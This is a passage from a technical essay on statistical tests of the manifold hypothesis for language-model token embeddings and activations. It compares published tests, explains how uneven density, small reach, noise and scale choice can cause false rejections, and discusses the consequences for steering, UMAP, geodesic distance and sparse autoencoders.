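Holding out some values would test whether the model represents them on a smooth curve or as separate, ordered points. A researcher could fit the age curve without any prompts whose answer is between 40 and 49, and then steer along it from 39 to 50. If each age were a separate direction, the model would switch from 39 to 50 somewhere in the middle without producing the ages in between. If the ages lie on a smooth curve and the spline bridges the gap correctly, the model should produce the missing ages in order, even though the spline was fitted without their averages.

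The test should include a straight segment from 39 to 50 for comparison, with the same part of the activation replaced on both paths. If the segment also produces the held-out ages, the curve is probably too straight there for the test to detect a bend, and a wider gap would be needed. If neither path produces them, the averages for those ages can help explain why. If the spline runs far from these averages, it was the wrong curve, and its failure doesn't show whether a better one exists. If it passes close to them and still fails to produce the ages, that would count against the claim that the model uses the curve.

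## What a rejection implies

The tests in the earlier sections address different claims, make different assumptions and control errors in different ways. Most used image data or open models released between 2019 and 2024.

| Test | Claim tested | Data | Main assumptions | Statistic | Error control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fefferman and colleagues | One manifold with limits on dimension, volume, reach and error | Any independent sample from a ball | None about the distribution | Smallest mean squared distance to a manifold | Limits errors in both directions | Too slow to run |
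| Lim and colleagues | No singularity near a point | Artificial shapes, a molecule, image pixels | Flat, evenly sampled neighbourhoods | Difference from a uniform disc | P-values, but the data determine the cut-off | Finds known singularities; unclear on images |
| Robinson and colleagues | One manifold, or one fibre bundle, of large reach | Token embeddings of four models | Reach chosen by eye, nearly even density | Change in the slope of neighbour counts | Level of 0.001 per token | After correction, rejects the manifold in all four models and the fibre bundle only in GPT-2 |
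| Curry and colleagues | One manifold, or one fibre bundle | Activations of a small game-playing transformer | Neighbours from independent situations | Slope of neighbour counts | None, judged by eye | Slopes differ between activations and sometimes rise |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Estimates follow the true dimension across layers | Image networks and language models | Each layer depends only on the one before | Rise in estimated dimension | Mathematical proof | Refutes the claim for image networks |
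| Brown and colleagues | One manifold rather than several | Image pixels | Enough images in each class | Image quality and dimension by class | Random groups and subsets as controls | Favours several manifolds on most data sets |
| Wang and Wang | One dimension within each class | Image pixels | Even density across 100 neighbours | Spread of local dimension estimates | Comparison with ellipsoids | Spread too large in every class |
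| Gupta and colleagues | Weekdays fill a continuous ring | Activations, mainly of Llama-3.1-8B | The ring lies in one plane | Positions of activations between days | Separate texts for fitting and testing | Seven clusters with gaps |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | The model uses a curve fitted to a concept | Mainly activations of Llama 3.1 8B | A smooth curve joins the averages | Closeness of steered outputs to normal ones | Comparison with straight lines | Curve beats straight line; shape between averages untested |

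The procedure of Fefferman and colleagues assumes the least, but nobody can run it. Every test that has produced a result assumes more, and if one of its assumptions is false, it can reject data that do come from a manifold.

### Assumptions that come with the manifold

Calculating a p-value requires a full description of how the data could have arisen. For a manifold test, that description includes a dimension, a reach that is large compared with the neighbourhoods, a nearly even density and little noise. It also includes a range of distances short enough for the manifold to look flat but long enough to contain neighbours. A tiny p-value means that some part of this description is probably false, but it doesn't show which part.

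The formula behind the neighbour counts makes the problem visible. *HomID* (2025), a benchmark for dimension estimators, gives it as

$$\frac{k}{N} = \Omega_d\,\rho\,r^d,$$

where $k$ of the $N$ data points lie within distance $r$ of a given point, $\rho$ is the density there and $\Omega_d$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. If the density is uneven, $\rho$ has to be replaced by $\bar\rho(r)$, the average density within distance $r$. In flat space, taking logarithms then gives

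$$\text{slope of } \log k \;=\; d \;+\; \text{slope of } \log\bar\rho(r),$$

with both slopes taken against $\log r$. The counts around one point reveal only the sum of the two terms. *Capacity Preserving Mapping for High-dimensional Data Visualization* (2019) treats a density that varies with distance as equivalent to a dimension that varies with distance.

### A flat plane that fails the test

Suppose a simulation scatters points over a flat plane without noise, and their density at distance $s$ from a chosen point is $10(1+s^2)$ per unit of area. The density is smooth, and the plane has no bends or edges. Averaged over many runs, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ is

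$$N(r) = 10\pi\left(r^2 + \tfrac12 r^4\right).$$

| Distance | Average count | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | |
| 1 | 47 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 377 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4,524 | 3.6 |

The slope should be 2 throughout. In a run with exactly these counts, the last two slopes have standard errors of about 0.20 and 0.07, so the p-value for a constant slope is about 0.005. With ten times as many points at the same distances, the p-value falls to about $10^{-18}$. More data makes the rejection more certain, although the plane is still a manifold. Since the slope rises, the test would also reject the fibre bundle hypothesis.

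Shorter distances help to isolate the cause of a rejection. With 100 times as many points, the average counts within 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are 32, 128 and 543. The slopes are then 2.02 and 2.08, and no test could detect the difference from so few neighbours. The slope also becomes constant at short distances from the joint of the lollipop, but it settles at 1 there, while points inside the disc give 2. So the researcher has to shorten the distances and then compare the slopes at different points, which are all the same on the plane.

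If the density is known, the researcher can correct for it by counting a neighbour at distance $s$ as $1/(1+s^2)$ of a point. The weighted count is then $10\pi r^2$ on average, which has a log-log slope of exactly 2. With real data, though, the researcher would have to estimate the density from the same points, and converting a count into a density requires knowing the dimension.

*Estimating Network Dimension When the Spectrum Struggles* (2023) avoids this circularity by linking each point to roughly the same number of neighbours and computing new positions from the links alone. These positions are more evenly spread, and TwoNN estimated their dimension accurately. The method could show whether differences in estimated dimension remain when the density is more even, but it might also smooth away a singularity.

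Uneven density can also lower an estimate of dimension. *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) drew points evenly from a five-dimensional space and projected them onto a sphere, which made their density uneven. The standard estimator gave too low a dimension, while a corrected version came much closer. The same problem could affect token embeddings. Earlier work cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* found that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones, so the density around a token may depend on how common it and its neighbours are.

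### Bends, noise and too few distances

A small reach can produce the same rejection as a singularity. For example, two parallel flat sheets 0.02 apart form a manifold of dimension 2 with a reach of 0.01. If points cover the sheets evenly, the slope around any point is 2 up to distance 0.02, jumps to 4 just beyond it as the ball reaches the other sheet, and falls to 2.3 at 0.04. To check for a small reach, an analyst can repeat the test at distances below the suspected gap or, where the data are too sparse, see which rejections remain as the assumed reach gets smaller.

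Robinson and colleagues define an irregularity as either a singularity or a place of high curvature, but in their discussion of limitations they write that rejecting regularity implies a singularity. The parallel sheets show that we can safely infer only that one or the other is present.

Noise is harmless to the fibre bundle test if it has the same number of dimensions everywhere. Robinson and colleagues note that the test should reject if the noise differs from token to token. The test would then be right to reject the fibre bundle, but the result would mislead someone asking whether the signal beneath the noise is a manifold. A better choice of neighbourhood cannot always fix this, because if the noise and the bends are about the same size, no neighbourhood can be larger than the noise and smaller than the bends. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025)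 calls this the noise-curvature dilemma and notes that more data will not necessarily help with noise.

There is some evidence of noise that depends on the token. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* followed token embeddings through the later part of training and measured how far each one strayed from its average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, rarer tokens strayed further (the correlation with log frequency was about −0.5). The correlation was −0.2 in one EuroBERT model and +0.1 in another. Some of this movement may be steady learning rather than noise. Still, one could repeat the slope test on several late checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, since an irregularity caused by noise should come and go between checkpoints, while a learned one should persist.

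The assumption about the range of distances is the hardest to satisfy. Doimo drew 32,000 points from cubes of known dimension and applied Gride at many scales. In dimensions 2 and 5, the estimate was nearly constant and correct over several orders of magnitude. A plateau this long is good evidence that the range is adequate. Long plateaus are much harder to get in higher dimensions because, as *HomID* notes, the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) found no estimator that performed satisfactorily on curved data of dimension above six, and many slopes reported for token embeddings are far above six. The survey recommends checking estimates against measures of curvature and topology.

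A common check is to discard some of the data and estimate the dimension again. *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020) found that local estimates can depend strongly on sample size for every estimator it compared. But this check is less informative in high dimensions. Discarding three quarters of the points doubles the distance to the nearest neighbour in 2 dimensions but increases it by only 2.8 percent in 50, so the second estimate covers almost the same distances as the first. A simulated smooth manifold, like the one suggested earlier for GPT-2, would be a better check.

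Finally, a manifold may have more dimensions than the test allows. A test with a limit of 20 should reject a smooth manifold of dimension 30, and raising the limit to 30 would remove the rejection. The slope test sets no limit. If GPT-2's token embeddings filled their 768-dimensional space evenly, and there were enough points to detect this, every slope would be 768 and the test would not reject. Its rejections are therefore not evidence that the embeddings are high-dimensional.

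### Which practices need a single manifold

Reporting one dimension per layer is not justified if the layer's activations do not lie on a single manifold. Schulte and Rügamer note that the Hausdorff dimension, a standard definition of dimension for whole sets, equals the highest dimension among the pieces when the set is a union of manifolds. Suppose 99 percent of a layer's activations lie on a piece of dimension 10 and 1 percent on a piece of dimension 40. The Hausdorff dimension is 40, but TwoNN returns about 10.1. Reporting the distribution of local dimensions would at least show that there are two pieces, if the local estimates are accurate enough.

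UMAP needs much less, because it builds its plots from links between near neighbours. But its overall layout can mislead. Three sheets that share an edge, like pages along a spine, can't lie flat in a plane, so UMAP has to overlap them or tear them apart, and a reader may mistake the tear for a gap in the data. The overall layout was already a weak basis for conclusions before anyone rejected a manifold. Robinson and colleagues quote UMAP's developers as conceding that it may be a poor choice when global structure matters most.

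Geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the data, can still be defined when the data has a singularity. On a figure-eight, for example, the shortest path through the crossing has a definite length. Between separate pieces, the distance is infinite because no path joins them. Robinson and colleagues draw this conclusion for tokens whose neighbourhood has an estimated dimension of zero, which would be isolated from all the others. Estimates of geodesic distance can also be badly wrong where parts of the data nearly touch. In the circle with a gap of 0.02, the two ends are 6.26 apart along the curve, but a program that links near neighbours would probably join them directly and report 0.02.

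A purely local manifold doesn't rescue geodesic distance, because over short distances there is hardly any need for it. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* uses the approximation

$$t^2 \approx r^2 - \tfrac{1}{12}\,\kappa\,r^4,$$

where $t$ is the straight-line distance between two points, $r$ the distance along the manifold and $\kappa$ the squared curvature in that direction. On a manifold of reach $\tau$, $\kappa$ is at most $1/\tau^2$. At $r=\tau/2$, the straight line is therefore at most about 1 percent shorter than the path along the manifold. Geodesic distance makes a difference only over longer distances, where the claim of a local manifold gives no guarantee. A curve for a single concept can supply what is missing, and that is how Wurgaft and colleagues use it.

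Interpolation and steering also usually need only a concept-level claim. Wurgaft and colleagues describe every steering method as a shortest path under some measure of distance. Ordinary steering uses straight-line distance, manifold steering uses distance along a curve fitted to natural activations, and a third kind uses differences in the model's output. None of these methods requires the layer's other activations to lie on a manifold. Gaps within the concept matter, however. If the weekday activations form seven separate clusters, replacing Monday with Tuesday can still work, but a point halfway between them need not correspond to anything the model normally computes.

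Sparse autoencoders don't assume that activations lie on a single manifold. Superposition predicts that activations lie on pieces of different dimensions, so anyone who believes in sparse features should expect a test to reject the manifold hypothesis for the whole layer. Curved concept manifolds are a bigger problem for sparse autoencoders than irregular layers are.

### A concept manifold inside an irregular layer

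Suppose a layer's activations have four coordinates. The first two represent the month as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the other two represent everything else in the text as a point on the lollipop. Every month can occur with every kind of text. The set of activations then has dimension 2 where the rest of the text lies on the stick and dimension 3 where it lies on the disc. The set is not a manifold where the rest of the text lies at the joint, so a perfect test would reject there for every month.

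The months still form a concept manifold. If we change only the month in a text, the activation moves around a perfect circle, even at the joint. We can move it around the circle without knowing about the lollipop.

If we replace the last two coordinates with 4,094 coordinates that vary freely, the circle of months is still there, but the layer has dimension 4,095 in a space of 4,096. Finding the circle therefore rules out only one dimension, and finding a hundred such circles, each in its own plane and independent of the others, rules out only a hundred.

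GPT-2 is a looser real example. Robinson and colleagues reject a manifold of large reach for its token embeddings, while Engels and colleagues found that days and months form rings in its seventh layer. These results concern different sets of points, so they could not conflict directly. A rejection would cast doubt on a concept manifold only if the irregularity lay in the part of the activation that represents the concept. One could check this by changing only the concept's value in each text, as Gupta and colleagues did with the days, and testing the differences between the resulting activations.

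### How much damage a rejection does

One reason to take rejections seriously is that other methods build on the manifold assumption. Robinson and colleagues compare it to the assumption that data follow a normal distribution, which a careful analyst checks before building a model on it. They warn that methods that explain language models as dynamical systems, whose state moves smoothly through a space, mostly depend on the tokens forming a manifold and may not apply to current models.

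Text can hit singularities often, even if few tokens are singular. A random point on the lollipop has no chance of landing exactly on the joint, but a token has the same embedding every time it appears, so if that embedding is at a singularity, the model receives the singular point itself. Suppose one in 1,000 tokens of ordinary text were irregular. A context of 4,096 tokens would contain about four on average, and if they occurred independently, 98 percent of contexts would contain at least one. As an earlier section showed, a single token at a place where the dimension changes makes the whole list of embeddings singular. If the irregular tokens were all at such places, nearly every text of that length would be a singular point. How common irregular tokens are in real text, and how many of them are singularities, is unknown.

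Defenders of smooth geometry can answer that a test may reject a hypothesis with high confidence even when the error is small. With enough data, a test will reject almost any exact idealisation, as it did the uneven plane. The comparison with the normal distribution also supports them, since averages remain useful for data that are only roughly normal. *Manifold Bandits* treats the result on token embeddings as a critique of a strong global assumption that its own method doesn't make. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* argues that its local hypothesis is enough for work with tangent spaces, the flat approximations to a manifold at single points. If a calculation uses one neighbourhood at a time, the failure of the approximation in a few neighbourhoods doesn't affect the results elsewhere.

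This defence is convincing for methods that use single concepts or small neighbourhoods, provided someone has checked those neighbourhoods. Failing to reject at the other tokens does not check them, because the test may have little power there. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* also acknowledges that its approximations hold only at distances much smaller than the reach, and the nearest token may already be too far away.

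An experiment could show which side is right for any particular method. A researcher could fit tangent spaces around tokens still irregular after correction and around ordinary tokens of similar frequency, then compare the errors on held-out neighbours. If the error were 5 percent at ordinary tokens and 6 percent at irregular ones, the rejection would hardly matter for that method. If the error at irregular tokens were instead 50 percent, the method would need to exclude them or treat them separately. A large error at both kinds of token would mean that the local assumption fails even where the test did not reject.
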